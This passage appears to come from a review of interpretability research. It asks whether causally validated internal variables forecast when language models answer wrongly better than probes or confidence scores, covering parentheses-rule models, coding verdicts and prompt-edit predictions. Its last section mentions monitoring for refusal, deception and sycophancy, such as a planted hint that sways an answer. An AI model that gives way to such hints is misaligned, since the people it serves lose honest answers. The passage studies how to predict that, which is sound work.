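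The causal methods' advantage was also narrower than it appears from the averages. A method can score well by recognizing problems on which the model often judges wrongly, even if it cannot tell a right verdict from a wrong one on the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every trained method for Qwen scored about 0.62 on new languages, so the causal methods' lead came mainly from identifying difficult problems.

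Transferring between benchmarks was harder still. For Qwen, every method trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. In the reverse direction, the probe scored 0.516, near chance, while value probing scored 0.695 and simulation 0.680, both close to the 0.669 for confidence.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the program was correct, regardless of the model's verdict. The causal methods had no advantage over the best non-causal method in either model, and value probing was significantly worse in gpt-oss when the language changed. This fits the theory behind the methods, because DAS had located the variable that determines the verdict, and a model can give a wrong verdict with high confidence.

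The program-correctness experiments included a consistency baseline called EigenScore, which measures how similar a model's activations are across several attempts at a problem. The task was to predict whether the model would succeed in at least half of its attempts. For Qwen, EigenScore scored 0.528 on the problems used for the language comparison, while the causal methods scored at least 0.83 even after a change of language. EigenScore was competitive on the practical tasks. This baseline partly fills the gap in the earlier study, but it uses activations, so the comparison doesn't show how well a measure of agreement between outputs alone would do.

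### Do better swaps mean better forecasts?

If causal validation makes forecasts more reliable, a variable with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) should be a better predictor. Huang and colleagues found that, on their original prompts, the AUC-ROC of forecasts based on a variable rose with its IIA, then leveled off as IIA approached 1. On a poster about the study, they made the stronger claim that IIA "reliably predicts" whether the output is correct.

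However, Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Suppose an early variable has the right value on 99% of the prompts that the model answers correctly and on 98% of those it gets wrong. Predicting correctness from whether this variable is right would give an AUC-ROC of 0.505. For a later variable that is right on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, the AUC-ROC would be 0.775. Both variables could have an excellent IIA, because researchers train and test the swaps on prompts that the model answers correctly, whereas the forecast also depends on how the variable behaves when the model fails.

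In some layers of gpt-oss, however, Campos and colleagues found that more successful swaps went with worse predictions. In layers 17 to 21, swaps produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but value probing on new languages scored 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, only 54–64% of swaps succeeded, yet value probing scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.68. In Qwen, layers with an IIA of 0.95 were still useful predictors.

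The layers involved suggest an explanation. Close to the output, a subspace may hold little more than the decision to say "Yes" or "No". Swapping it would then reliably change the answer, but the subspace may no longer contain the information about uncertainty that would help identify a wrong answer. Campos and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend choosing the layer by how well it predicts held-out answers instead of by its IIA.

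### A useful predictor that works against the behavior

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in small transformers that reliably predicted a behavior without producing it. The argument for causal measures implies that such a pattern should be an unreliable guide to the behavior.

Researchers trained 270 models to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because its second closing parenthesis has no partner. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they disagreed about strings like this one.

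Using only strings of the familiar kind, the researchers then looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Among two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. On models held out from the analysis, the presence of a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.85. A model's depth, width and training settings predicted it better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and training settings absent from the rest, the AUC-ROC was 0.73 for the attention heads and only 0.54 for depth, width and training settings.

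To test whether the heads caused the behavior, Li and colleagues made all attention uniform over the earlier tokens. As expected, this made models follow the nesting rule less if they had a head that attended to the unmatched positions on the new strings. But it made models follow the rule more if they had the other main type of head, which switches its attention depending on how the string ends. The second type is therefore a sign that a model has learned the nesting rule, even though it interferes with applying the rule. The researchers suggest that it might be a side effect of learning the rule, or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

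The causal results carried over poorly from familiar strings to new ones. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed behavior on new strings substantially. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24.

In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, for example changing "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" to "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76, but removing the pattern left the models' behavior essentially unchanged.

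These experiments show that a measure can forecast behavior without causing it, but they don't show whether such a measure forecasts better than a variable found with DAS. Li and colleagues used ablation and did not test an aligned variable against their attention patterns. They also forecast which rule a model would follow, not which of its answers would be wrong. Their method needs many similar models to establish that the pattern and the rule occur together. A developer with one large model may not have these, in which case the argument for a variable that the model uses is stronger.

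### Refusal, deception and everyday behavior

Correctness is a convenient target because researchers can often check it automatically. UnlearnHP is the only task in these comparisons that involves refusal, and its results are mixed. On the original prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.940 and simulation scored 0.919. On the changed prompts, simulation scored 0.07 below confidence in one comparison and 0.03 above it in another. The test is also narrow, because the model was following an instruction to hide what it knew about a series of novels rather than deciding whether a request was harmful. None of these studies compares a causally validated measure with a probe on sycophancy or deception.

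Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested forecasts on a much wider range of behavior, though without causally validated measures. Their automated system searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behavior and edited the prompt to find the cause. For each edit, it sampled the model again and measured how often the behavior still occurred. In one case, a model had made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names.

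The researchers then gave AI agents the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder and two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictor agents from three model families.

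The studies of correctness don't include a baseline in which a capable model reads the question and the answer without access to activations. Such a model might spot many errors, and a causal measure would be worth the extra effort only if it added to what that model could detect.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools failed because they almost never indicated that the relevant feature of the prompt caused the behavior. The tools usually described both, but the agent had to guess the connection. Interchange interventions test for such connections, but they need a hypothesis about the variable in advance, and nobody had specified the behaviors in this study beforehand.

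Training on the results of the edits worked better. Two models that learned to predict how edits would change their own behavior also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", would change their answer, though their training included no prompts of this kind. This is close to a test of sycophancy, and researchers didn't need to locate a variable inside the model to get the predictions.
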